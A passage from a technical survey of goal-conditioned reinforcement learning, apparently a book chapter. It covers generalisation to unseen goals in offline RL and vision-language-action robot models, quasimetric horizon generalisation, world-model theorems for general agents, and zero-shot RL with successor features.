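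Yang and colleagues aim to reduce the shift without knowing the test goals. They prove that a uniform training distribution minimises the worst case when there is a cap on how concentrated the test distribution can be, so they propose giving rare pairs more weight. Reweighting cannot add pairs that are missing from the training data, because multiplying their zero weight by any number still gives zero.

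Their method, GOAT, adds this idea to WGCSL. It multiplies the imitation loss of each relabelled sample by

w = u(s, g) × exp(βA(s, a, g)) × k(A(s, a, g)).

The exponential gives more weight to good actions. The factor k is 1 when the advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 when it is below, so poor actions have little effect on training. GOAT estimates which pairs are rare by training five value networks from different random initial weights and measuring how much their outputs differ. The factor u rises from 0.5 where the outputs agree to 1 where they differ most.

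Yang and colleagues tested it on nine groups of simulated robot tasks, most with an arm and one with a hand. In one group, the object and its goal are always on the right side of a table in the training data. The in-distribution test keeps both there, and three further tests move the start, the goal or both to the left. The nine groups contain 9 in-distribution and 17 out-of-distribution tasks, each with 200 random goals.

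| Method | 9 in-distribution tasks | 17 out-of-distribution tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT with expectile regression | 91.2% | 70.9% |
| GOAT | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| WGCSL | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| CQL+HER | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| GCSL | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| DDPG+HER | 44.6% | 23.7% |
| Behaviour cloning, original goals | 59.5% | 21.7% |

(Expectile regression is a change to how the value networks learn, intended to reduce the effect of unseen actions.)

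In 2023 these were the best results on the benchmark, which Yang and colleagues had built for the purpose. Every method in the table still did worse on the new goals, and the averages combine tasks with very different drops. GOAT fell from 97% to between 88% and 94% when an arm had to pick up objects on the unfamiliar side of the table, but from 77% to 29% when the arm had to slide a puck farther than in training. Sliding the puck a different distance requires a different force, so the familiar actions may not be enough.

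The results also qualify the lesson of the semicircle, since pessimism evidently doesn't always confine an agent to its data. CQL+HER beat both kinds of unweighted cloning on the 17 new tasks. When the arm only had to reach to the other side, CQL+HER succeeded 94.5% of the time, against 30.4% for behaviour cloning.

Most of GOAT's improvement came from better imitation rather than from its correction for distribution shift. On the 17 new tasks, relabelling raised behaviour cloning from 21.7% to 28.8%, and weighting by advantage added 24.3 points. The correction, a factor for rare pairs, added 4.5 points. A policy that copies noisy actions will fail to reach new goals for the same reason it fails to reach old ones, so a fair test of generalisation needs a competent policy.

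### Instructions absent from training

Many current robot policies take goals expressed in language. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs the robot's movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model trained on large amounts of images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. The initial training could weaken the argument from support, because an instruction absent from the demonstrations may still consist of words and objects that appeared many times in the earlier data.

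Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this helps less than one might hope. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) tests new combinations of familiar skills. For example, a model might be trained on demonstrations of putting a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate, then tested on putting the yellow cube on the green plate. Each pick and each placement appears in training, but not in that combination. Fine-tuned models succeeded on 88.8% to 97.4% of attempts at demonstrated combinations and 2.0% to 50.9% of attempts at new ones.

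When given a new goal, a robot often carries out a different task correctly. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 new tasks set in the scenes of LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark. All were feasible, but each instruction either named a different object from the task the model had practised in that scene or asked for a longer task. The study counted how often each model did the instructed task and how often it did the practised one.

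| Model | Did the instructed task | Did the old training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some new tasks are hard partly because they require unfamiliar movements. To separate this from the models' tendency to repeat the old task, Fang and colleagues removed the old target object from 15 of the tasks and kept the instructions the same. Average success rose from 20% to 40%. So the models could perform many of the movements, but the familiar object had led them to do something else.

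This is the same kind of shortcut as in the five-state environment. If each scene in the demonstrations goes with one task, the image alone predicts the action, and a policy can reach a low loss without using the instruction. When Fang and colleagues left the instruction out, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 69.1% of the standard LIBERO tasks and π0.5 on 51.7%. *LangForce* (2026) reports a more direct comparison on 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, where a model scored 44.6% when trained without instructions and 47.8% when trained with them. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that a policy uses its goal input.

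In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model given a meaningless string of letters instead of an instruction still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, as it had in training. When the salad dressing was removed from the scene, the model reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing.

The models do learn to use the instruction where the training data makes it necessary. One part of LIBERO uses a single scene for several tasks, so only the instruction distinguishes them. There, the three models in Fang and colleagues' test succeeded at least 95% of the time with instructions and at most about 10% without. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which traces the effect of the instruction inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, also reports mixed results. Both models reacted strongly to words for directions and to an empty instruction,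 but much less to rephrasing or to the mention of an object that wasn't there. Rephrasing doesn't change the task, so only the weak reaction to a missing object is a problem.

A policy can also rely on the instruction and neglect the scene. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes policies that respond to a familiar instruction with a familiar movement, even when the scene has changed and requires a different one. It proposes training data that pair one instruction with mirrored scenes, so that the words alone no longer determine the action. In both cases the policy relies on whichever input was sufficient in training, so it can fail when a new pairing of scene and instruction requires it to use the other.

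Performance tends to fall further as tasks differ more from the demonstrations. VLA-Arena, a benchmark with 11 groups of tasks, trains models on its easiest level and tests them on two harder ones. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded about 69% of the time on the training level, 38% on the next and 26% on the hardest. On the longest tasks, every model's success rate was close to zero at both harder levels. The levels also add distracting objects and safety constraints, so not all of the decline is due to new goals.

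*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tested robots on more clearly new tasks, ten activities absent from pretraining, such as untying shoelaces, ironing and shaking hands. VLAs trained from scratch on the same robot's data made less than 1% of the progress needed to complete them. DreamZero, a model that generates video of the future along with its actions, averaged 39.5%. On a second robot, the pretrained π0.5 completed 7.5% of its attempts, GR00T N1.6 12.5% and DreamZero 22.5%. The pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, which earned partial credit but rarely finished the task.

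*VLA-GAUGE* (2026) compared 12 models without further training and found that those with more parameters did not consistently perform better. Average scores were low on new instances of familiar kinds of task, and lower still on unfamiliar kinds.

There is also evidence that goal-conditioned policies can generalize. *RDT2* (2026) tested its model on robots, objects, scenes and instructions that were all absent from the training data. The test used newly bought objects and excluded any instruction that also occurred in training. The robot could pick up a named object, put it in a named place, wipe a table, press a button or shake something, though the paper acknowledges that the success rate was not high. These are basic actions, and some test instructions may have been close paraphrases of training instructions. Even so, the model sometimes succeeded when several parts of its input were new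 at once, which a policy that only replayed its demonstrations could not do.

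## When goal-conditioned policies do reach new goals

A goal-conditioned policy can reach a goal it never practised if something links its action for the new state-goal pair to an action it has learned for a familiar pair. The network's structure or a better choice of training goals can provide this link. Where either works, the agent needs only a single pass through a network to get some of the benefits of planning, which is the best practical argument for policies. There is also a theoretical argument that policies and world models are more similar than they appear, because a policy that is good enough at a rich set of goals already contains the information in a world model.

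### Long trips built from short ones

Suppose a policy steers well towards anything nearby. To reach a distant goal, the agent could pick a waypoint on the way, head for it, and then pick another. Myers and colleagues call a policy planning-invariant if the waypoints make no difference, because it already takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w is the waypoint that a planner picks between s and g.

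A bad planner could pick useless waypoints, so the definition only helps with a good one. Myers and colleagues use a planner based on a quasimetric, which is a distance that can differ between the way there and the way back. It is zero from a state to itself, positive between different states, and obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g) for every w.

An ordinary distance must also be the same in both directions, but the number of steps between two states often isn't. A robot may drop off a ledge in one step and need 40 to climb back. Myers and colleagues use a quasimetric derived from the discounted chance of being at the goal. In a deterministic environment where the shortest trip takes k steps, it equals k × log(1/γ), so it is proportional to the number of steps. The planner picks a waypoint that makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so the waypoint lies on a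 shortest path.

Horizon generalisation means that a policy which is optimal for all start-goal pairs less than some distance c apart is also optimal at every greater distance. Myers and colleagues use a doubling argument to prove that a policy has this property if it always picks the action that minimises the quasimetric to the goal.

Suppose c = 10 and the goal is 70 steps away. By assumption, the policy acts optimally for every pair less than 10 steps apart. If a goal is 18 steps away, some state on a shortest path is 9 steps from both the agent and the goal. The policy takes the same action for the goal as for that waypoint. This action is optimal for reaching the waypoint and, because the waypoint is on a shortest path, for reaching the goal too. The same reasoning covers every pair less than 20 steps apart. Repeating it covers pairs less than 40 steps apart, then less than 80, which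 includes the goal at 70.

In the other direction, the policy takes the same action for a goal 70 steps away as for a waypoint 35 steps away. That action is also the same for a waypoint 17 steps away and for one 8 steps away, and the policy has mastered trips of that last length. After one step the goal is 69 steps away, and the same reasoning applies. The waypoints exist only in the proof. At run time the policy takes the distant goal as input and outputs an action directly.

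Planning invariance is essential here. Myers and colleagues also construct policies without it that are optimal for every goal up to H steps away but wrong at H + 1 steps.

### What the doubling argument assumes

The argument holds only if the policy can make short trips everywhere in the state space. If it can't get through one particular doorway, every long route through that doorway fails, even if the policy handles the rest of the building well. A policy that moves at random is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores the goal, but it does poorly even on nearby goals, so it has no success on short trips to extend to longer ones.

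For the same reason, the theorem doesn't apply to states that training never covered. The policy hasn't mastered any short trips to a goal in an unexplored room, so the doubling can't start there. Myers and colleagues mention that symmetries of the environment might help, but relying on them would require an additional assumption.

A learned distance can be wrong even when it satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose a wall separates two points that are 70 steps apart by the shortest route around it. A network could estimate the distance correctly for every pair of points less than 10 steps apart, yet estimate longer distances as if a 12-step tunnel ran through the wall. The agent would then walk to the mouth of the imaginary tunnel and get stuck. The induction fails here because the tunnel has no states inside it to serve as waypoints. The triangle inequality only prevents a distance from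 being longer than the sum of its parts, so training has to prevent it from being too short.

### Tests of horizon generalisation

Myers and colleagues began with a maze small enough that every distance could be stored in a table. They recorded 3,000 trajectories of 50 random steps, which connected only 14% of the possible start-goal pairs, and estimated distances from the recorded travel times. Then they corrected the table by repeatedly replacing each d(s, g) with the smallest d(s, w) + d(w, g) until nothing changed. A policy following the corrected table had nearly perfect horizon generalisation. They note that the correction closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. So the policy can reach distant goals without searching at test time, but only because the whole maze was searched beforehand.

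Most problems are too large for a table, so a network has to estimate the distances. In the same maze, Myers and colleagues trained small networks by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish states that followed a given state and action from states that did not. They compared several designs by η, the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance to the goal doubles. Networks that measured the straight-line distance between encodings of the state and the goal had an η of about 0.5. CMD-1, whose architecture obeys the triangle inequality whatever its weights are, reached about 0.8. If a policy always succeeds on trips of 10 steps, its success rate on trips of 80 steps would be about 51% at η = 0.8 and about 13% at η = 0.5.

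Myers and colleagues also define a policy's reach, which adds up its success over all distances, and show that it becomes infinite once η is 0.5 or more. This is correct, because each doubling of the distance at worst halves the success rate but doubles the range of distances it applies to. But calling the reach infinite makes the result sound better than it is, because when η is below 1, the success rate still falls towards zero as goals get farther away.

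The results on simulated robots were similar but weaker. A four-legged robot trained on goals at most 10 metres away kept some, but never all, of its success at greater distances. How much it kept depended on both the learning algorithm and the architecture. CMD-1 again kept more of its success than a contrastive method without the quasimetric, both in a winding maze for the same robot and with a simulated humanoid. Obeying the triangle inequality clearly helps, but it doesn't produce the full generalisation that the theorem describes.

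### Training on imagined goals

The alternative to changing the network is to add the state-goal pairs that relabelling leaves out. TD-Aug, by Lawson and colleagues, trains a generative model of the states that the mixture of data-collecting policies could reach and uses its samples as extra training goals.

The model is a geometric horizon model, which takes a state and an action and produces one future state without generating the states in between. That future state is k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so on average it is 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. In the point mazes, Lawson and colleagues used γ = 0.998, for an average of 500 steps.

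The recorded trajectories are too short to provide many such samples, so the model learns partly from its own predictions. This is temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in the name. If the data contain a step from s to s′ followed by the action a′, the distribution M of future states should satisfy

M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ E[ M(· | s′, a′) ],

where P is the distribution of the next state. In other words, a future state of s is either the next state or a future state of the next state.

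Suppose one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C. The model learns from the second that C is a possible future of B, and from the first that the futures of B are also futures of A. It can then produce C as a goal for the action recorded at A, although no trajectory contains both A and C. Since a′ is also a recorded action, the method avoids the overestimation that occurs in offline Q-learning.

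With γ = 0.998, however, the recorded next state gets only 0.2% of the weight, and the model's predictions get the other 99.8%. Samples from a model trained this way were diffuse and sometimes lay behind the agent. Lawson and colleagues therefore follow the recorded trajectory for a random number of steps before switching to the model's predictions. A second discount, ω, controls how far they follow it. If ω were 0.98, recorded states would get about 10% of the weight. The drawback is a bias towards the places that each data-collecting policy visited on its own.

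Half of the goals in each training batch are then imagined, and half come from later in the same trajectory. The policy still learns to imitate the recorded action. Lawson and colleagues prove that, with a perfect model and only imagined goals, this amounts to weighting each recorded action by how likely it is to lead to the goal if the agent behaves like the mixture from then on. At a junction where half the trajectories turn left and half turn right, a goal on the left would mostly be paired with the left turn. This is a single step of improvement on the recorded behaviour, so the resulting policy may not take the shortest route.

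The table shows percentage success rates averaged over three random seeds, next to the best result from the earlier offline methods that Lawson and colleagues tested on the same tasks.

| Tasks | Behaviour cloning | With TD-Aug | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four point mazes, coordinates as input | 31 | 79 | 58 (QRL) |
| Two ant mazes, images as input | 29 | 56 | 69 (HIQL) |
| Three manipulation tasks | 13 | 52 | 29 (GCIQL) |

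(QRL learns a quasimetric. In HIQL, one policy sets subgoals for another. GCIQL learns values using only recorded actions.)

The point mazes provide the clearest evidence, because Lawson and colleagues tried several sources of imagined goals there. A model trained only on recorded futures can't join trajectories, and it raised the average success rate from 31% to 37%. Rolling out a model that predicts one step at a time raised it to 46%. So most of the improvement came from long-range goals that combine several trajectories, not from having more goals. In the largest maze, TD-Aug raised behaviour cloning's success rate from 0% to 54%.

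QRL also reached 54% in that maze, so a quasimetric can work just as well over long distances. But in a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, QRL reached only 2%, compared with 66% for TD-Aug. This may be because a single distance can't adequately summarize a trip whose outcome depends so much on chance.

On images, part of the gain from adding goals only made up for a change of architecture. Lawson and colleagues had to use a policy with an autoencoder to generate goals in a compact latent space, and that policy scored 29% before they added any goals, compared with 45% for standard behaviour cloning on the same tasks. Adding goals raised its score to 56%, still well below HIQL's 69%.

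In the manipulation tasks, each training trajectory contained a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, while the test required several in a row. TD-Aug scored 52%, compared with 44% for behaviour cloning with the original, longer recordings. Performance varied a lot between tasks, from 84% with two cubes to 31% with three.

TD-Aug depends on its data much as the quasimetric methods do. Its imagined goals are meant to be states that the mixture of policies could reach, so it fills in missing pairs and longer distances but cannot reach parts of the environment that the recordings don't cover. It also relies on a model to predict the future correctly. If the model generates a goal on the wrong side of a wall, the policy learns a wrong action for that goal.

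### Larger networks

Some evidence suggests that larger networks generalise to more goals. In their study of stitching, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that the size of the value network mattered much more than the learning rule. Larger networks narrowed the gap between familiar and unseen pairs for temporal-difference methods and also for Monte Carlo methods, which learn only from the outcomes in each trajectory and so have no explicit way to join trajectories.

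However, Ghugare and colleagues saw no improvement on unseen pairs when they added layers to the Decision Transformer, and the models with more parameters in *VLA-GAUGE* did not consistently do better. The *VLA-GAUGE* comparison is weak evidence about size because the models also differ in training data and design. The Decision Transformer result is more relevant because Ghugare and colleagues changed the network and kept the task the same.

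Adding layers doesn't add the missing pairs to the behaviour-cloning loss, which may be why depth affects value networks and imitation differently. Architecture can matter a great deal even in very small networks. Myers and colleagues compared maze networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, and their horizon generalisation ranged from poor to good depending on the form of the distance and the training loss.

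### The world model inside a general policy

A policy can also learn about the environment's dynamics without having a world model in its design. In *General agents contain world models* (2025; conference version titled *General agents need world models*), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that a policy must learn about these dynamics if it is good at enough goals. The theorem concerns the information in the policy, not how the agent uses it.

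The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and there is a route from every state to every other. The policy is deterministic and can use the history as well as the goal. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the door and later the window, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

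The main premise is a regret bound, a limit on how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal ψ of depth n or less,

P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves ψ).

If the best policy reaches a goal half the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must reach it at least 45% of the time. The bound applies to every goal, though it doesn't require high success on hard ones. If the agent always fails at even one goal that another policy could reach, δ is 1.

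Given this premise, the policy alone determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of depth 10 and 0.075 for goals of depth 100.

The proof extracts these probabilities by giving the policy a goal that can be met in two ways. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a door succeeds with an unknown probability p. The goal is either to begin with action a and then have at most k successes in ten attempts, or to begin with action b and then have more than k. The robot's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. If p is 0.7, more than k successes is the likelier outcome for every k up to 6, and at most k is likelier from 7 onwards. An optimal policy therefore switches from b to a at k = 7, and an observer can use the switch to estimate that p is roughly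 0.7. The same procedure works for every other transition.

Goals that concern only the next state are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for all of them and contain no information about the transition probabilities.

They also tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth their agents failed completely on some goals, so the regret bound did not hold, but the average failure rate was low. The average error of the extracted model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. So the result may not depend on competence at every goal, though the evidence comes from a tiny environment.

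### Objections to the theorem

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that realistic agents are not competent everywhere. They prove that if a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and isn't optimal, then for any δ below 1 it breaks the regret bound on some sufficiently deep goal. Roughly, this is because small shortfalls multiply. If a policy is 1% less likely than the best one to complete a subgoal, and the goal repeats that subgoal 69 times, the policy's chance of completing them all is less than half of the best possible.

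This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds for a fixed depth, but it undercuts a consequence that Richens and colleagues draw from it, that even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an arbitrarily accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. No imperfect policy of the kind Lu and colleagues consider meets that condition at every depth. But these policies have no memory, so they can't keep count of completed subgoals unless the state records it. Richens and colleagues allow policies with memory, which the impossibility result doesn't cover.

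Lu and colleagues propose to examine one transition at a time instead. An agent might complete purchases on a website with an accurate model of the login and checkout steps and a wrong model of pages it never needs. If the agent meets the regret bound on a set of goals that isolate one transition, with δ below 0.5, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

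With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 10, this gives 0.09, compared with 0.25 from the original theorem. But their procedure needs the true probability to certify the transition, so it can confirm that an agent has learned something the tester already knows but can't certify an estimate of dynamics that nobody has measured.

The goals used in the proof are also open to criticism. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that act partly at random, if δ is below 0.5, and to agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough for deterministic policies, so the agent has to master a smaller set of goals.

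But Cifuentes also points out that these goals require little skill. They have no time limit, so after choosing its first action the agent can wander at random until it has made the required attempts. It only needs to calculate which alternative is more likely. With a penalty for taking too long, wandering would no longer be optimal, and Cifuentes notes that the result might then be false. The goals that people give robots nearly always come with such a penalty.

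### What the theorem implies for policies and planners

If an agent must handle many long goals and its goal-conditioned policy contains an accurate world model, then learning the policy is at least as hard as learning the model, as Richens and colleagues conclude. For such agents, the theorem weakens the common argument that goal-conditioned policies avoid the difficulty of learning a world model.

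The proof is less informative about the policies that most experiments use. Reaching one state or matching one image is a goal of depth 1, where the bound on the error becomes infinite. The proof also relies on either-or goals, which cannot be given to a policy whose goal space contains only positions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) illustrates how little information a single task may involve. If nothing is known about an environment with n states and m actions, learning the optimal policy for an ordinary reward provides exactly n log m bits about it. With 4,096 states and four actions, that is 8,192 bits, or two per state, just enough to record the best action in each state. A full set of transition probabilities would also describe what the other actions do.

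The theorem also assumes competence, so it can't show that training on some goals produces competence on others. A vision-language-action model that carries out 0.4% of its new instructions falls far short of the regret bound, so the theorem implies nothing useful about what its policy contains.

Even a policy that contains an accurate model may not use it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the model is present in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. They suggest that learning a suitable set of simple tasks could, in principle, provide enough knowledge to generalise to any task. For a goal outside the goal space, turning that knowledge into actions would still take an extra step, such as extracting the model and giving it to a planner.

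## Writing a goal as a function

A planner can pursue goals that fit no goal space of positions or images because it takes its goal as a function. Let τ = (s₁, …, s_H) be a predicted trajectory, where H is the planning horizon. A goal function J(τ) gives the trajectory a score, and higher scores are better. In the two-room task, with the point's predicted position as the state, it could take any of these forms:

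| Goal | Goal function J(τ) |
|---|---|
| End at g | −‖s_H − g‖ |
| Keep at least 5 pixels away from b | −(number of steps with ‖s_t − b‖ < 5) |
| End at g₁ or g₂ | −(the smaller of ‖s_H − g₁‖ and ‖s_H − g₂‖) |
| End at g without touching a strip of floor | −‖s_H − g‖ − λ × (number of steps on the strip) |
| Spend half the steps in each room | −(difference between the numbers of steps in the two rooms) |

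Here ‖ ‖ stands for distance in pixels, and λ sets the cost of each step on the strip.

The first row works for any g, so every goal state can be written as a goal function, but not every goal function corresponds to a goal state. If the square is divided into 64 by 64 cells, there are 4,096 goal states. A yes-or-no function of the final cell can accept any set of cells, so there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ such functions, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Functions that depend on the route add many more.

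One workaround is to find the state that scores best and give it to a goal-conditioned policy as its goal. This can work with two acceptable targets, because the policy's value function can estimate which is closer. It can't work for the strip, because the target is the same point with or without the strip, so the policy receives the same input and takes the same route. *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (2024) tried this workaround on simulated robots whose tasks were defined by rewards, giving a goal-conditioned policy the highest-reward state in the dataset as its goal for each task. This policy did significantly worse than HILP, a method described below that adapts to the reward function itself. One likely reason is that a single state of a running robot doesn't specify that the robot should keep running.

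Even an ordinary reward function, which gives each state a number and adds up the numbers along the route, can't express the goal in the last row of the table. That goal is to spend half the steps in each room, so a step in the left room would have to raise the score up to the halfway point and lower it afterwards. A reward can do that only if the state includes a count of earlier steps. So goal functions over trajectories can express more than rewards over states, which can express more than goal states.

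### Combining goals and constraints

Du and Kaelbling (2024), in *Compositional Generative Modeling*, give a general rule for combining a goal with a model of the environment. They start with a generative model p(τ) of the trajectories that are possible there, whatever their purpose. They multiply it by a function r(τ, s, g) that is high for trajectories from s to g and low for the rest:

q(τ) ∝ p(τ) r(τ, s, g).

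The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the products still need rescaling to add up to 1. A plan is a sample from q. A constraint adds another factor, c(τ), which is low for trajectories that break it. Neither p nor r needs further training.

For example, suppose the model allows just three trajectories, and the task is to reach g without touching the strip:

| Trajectory | p | r (ends at g) | c (stays off the strip) | Product | q |
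|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the strip to g | 0.6 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 2% |
| Around the strip to g | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 98% |
| To some other place | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

Without the constraint, the route across the strip would have had a probability of 67%.

Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum, so log r + log c serves as the goal function J, and each constraint adds a penalty to the score. The factor p keeps the plan realistic, but if p(τ) is zero for the trajectory that the task needs, no choice of r can make q positive. A model of whole trajectories may also be biased towards routes that were common in its training data, a bias that is not built into a world model that predicts one step at a time from a chosen action.

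The factors also need suitable weights. Suppose the direct route crosses the strip in 4 steps and reaches g, while the route around it is still 10 pixels short at the end of the planning horizon. By the formula in the first table, the direct route scores −4λ and the other scores −10. The planner crosses the strip if λ is 1 and goes around it if λ is 5. Du and Kaelbling leave the automatic choice of weights, and of which models to combine, to future work.

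Sampling from a product is also harder than writing it down. Suppose two models each generate a trajectory step by step. Multiplying their next-step probabilities doesn't give the product of the two models, because a step that is likely under both may lead somewhere with no continuation that is likely under both. The correct calculation sums over all possible continuations. Diffusion models, which gradually turn noise into a trajectory, have a similar problem: adding their outputs gives the wrong distribution. Du and Kaelbling correct this with extra sampling steps at each noise level.

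### Where the function comes from

The formulas for the two rooms assume that the point's position is available. A latent world model predicts only a list of numbers, so the goal function needs another source of information about what those numbers mean.

The simplest source of a goal function is a picture of the desired outcome. The planner of Sobal and colleagues measures the distance in latent space between this picture and its predictions. This method needs no labels, but someone has to supply the picture, and the distance counts every difference the encoder records, including those the user doesn't care about.

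A second option is to train a small network to predict physical quantities, such as a block's position, from the latent state. Any formula over those quantities can then serve as a goal function. But training this network requires recordings with known positions, and the network can work only if the encoder kept that information.

Some goals, such as "the cloth is folded", are hard to write as a formula even when every position is known. A classifier trained on examples of success and failure can supply the factor r instead. Du and Kaelbling mention methods that build each factor from a separately trained classifier. A new goal of this kind needs new examples, so some training has to happen after the goal is specified.

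Describing goals in language avoids the need for examples of each one. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a video-language model that places sentences and eight-frame clips in a shared space. One network is trained to translate a clip's position in that space into a sequence of the world model's latent states. Sentences lie slightly apart from the clips they describe, so a second network moves them closer. Both networks train on video without captions. A prompt such as "run" then yields a sequence of target states, and the score is the similarity between these and the predicted states. If the robot is lying on the ground when it should be running, the two sequences don't line up at first, so GenRL slides one along the other to find the best match.

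GenRL trains a new policy for each prompt rather than searching for a plan. It does this training in the world model instead of the real environment. On 14 tasks whose behaviours were present in the data, it scored 0.80 on average, where 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is an expert's.

Some goal functions need to cover several steps, as one of the baselines shows. It computes its score the other way round, by predicting the video-language embedding from the world model's states and comparing it with the prompt. This baseline averaged 0.30 with an image-language model that sees single frames and 0.70 with the video-language model. For a simulated walker, the image and video versions scored 1.01 and 0.94 when it was told to stand, 0.21 and 0.91 when told to walk, and 0.05 and 0.70 when told to run. A single frame can show that a robot is standing, but it is much weaker evidence that the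 robot is running. The two models also differ in their training, so the number of frames may not explain the whole gap.

A language model could also write the goal function as code, or a vision-language model could answer a question about predicted frames, such as "is the cup upright?". Code has to refer to named quantities, so it needs a decoded state. Questions about images need frames, so a latent world model would need a decoder. Mazzaglia and colleagues similarly note that language models usually need an environment with a text interface or some way to turn observations and actions into text.

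### Policies that take a reward function as input

Zero-shot reinforcement learning falls between the goal-conditioned policy and the planner. It accepts a reward function at test time, as a planner can, but doesn't search. During training, it learns a policy π(a | s, w) for a family of reward functions, each described by a list of numbers w. At test time, it calculates w from the new reward and runs the policy. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, rule out both further training and planning at test time, and treat goal-conditioned policies as the special case in which each task is a goal state.

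**Successor features** are a way to separate what the agent will encounter from how much it is worth. Suppose d features φ₁(s), …, φ_d(s) describe each state, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = φ(s) · w = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to encounter:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ], starting from state s and action a.

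The value of an action is then Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. If one feature is 1 in the left room and another is 1 near the door, ψ holds the discounted time that the policy will spend in each place, and w holds the reward for each unit of that time. If the rewards change, evaluating the same policy requires no new learning. To find a good policy for each set of rewards, the universal version also takes w as an input and picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, w) · w.

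When the reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of the features, the usual choice is the closest one by least squares. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives the formula

w = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[rφ],

where E is an average over the recorded data.

**Forward-backward representations** learn their own features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, start from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the discounted number of times that a policy will visit s′ after taking action a in s. For a fixed policy, the value of an action is the sum over all s′ of M(s, a, s′) r(s′). They approximate M by the product of two networks,

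M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, w) · B(s′) ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the data. F describes the future of the current state, and B describes the ways of reaching s′. If w is set to E[r(s)B(s)], an average over the data, the sum becomes simply

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, w) · w.

The policy for w picks the action that maximises this expression, so it picks the best action according to its own value function. No single change of action can improve the policy, so it is optimal. If the approximation is exact, this holds for every bounded reward.

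Several of the goals from the two-room table have simple codes. The code w is B(g) for reaching g, B(g) − λB(b) for reaching g while avoiding b, and B(g₁) + B(g₂) for reaching the nearer of two equally good targets. Touati and Ollivier ran policies of the last two kinds in mazes, on a robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man. They showed successful trajectories but reported no success rates for these tasks. They did measure success on plain goal-reaching, where the best version matched a goal-conditioned baseline.

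**HILP** learns an encoding φ in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. As Di Ventura and colleagues describe it, the method then trains a policy for each direction w, with a reward for moving that way:

r_w(s, s′) = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · w.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes two ways to specify this policy's task. For a goal state g, w points from φ(s) towards φ(g), while for any other reward, w is computed by least squares.

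**Functional reward encodings** replace the weighted sum with a transformer that compresses a set of sampled states and their rewards into w. The transformer trains on a mixture of goal-reaching rewards, linear rewards and rewards produced by random neural networks. This method allows more kinds of reward, but how well the policy handles a new one depends on how well the training mixture covers the tasks people later ask for.

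### A reward outside the features

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with five positions, numbered −2 to 2, and can step left, step right or stay. The data contain each position equally often. The only features are the constant 1 and the position x, so the policies can represent only rewards that are linear in x. The task's reward is 1 for every step the robot spends at position 1 and 0 elsewhere.

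In this case, E[φφᵀ] is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, and E[rφ] is (0.2, 0.2). So w is (0.2, 0.1), and the policy maximises 0.2 + 0.1x instead of the real reward.

| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fit with 1 and x | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
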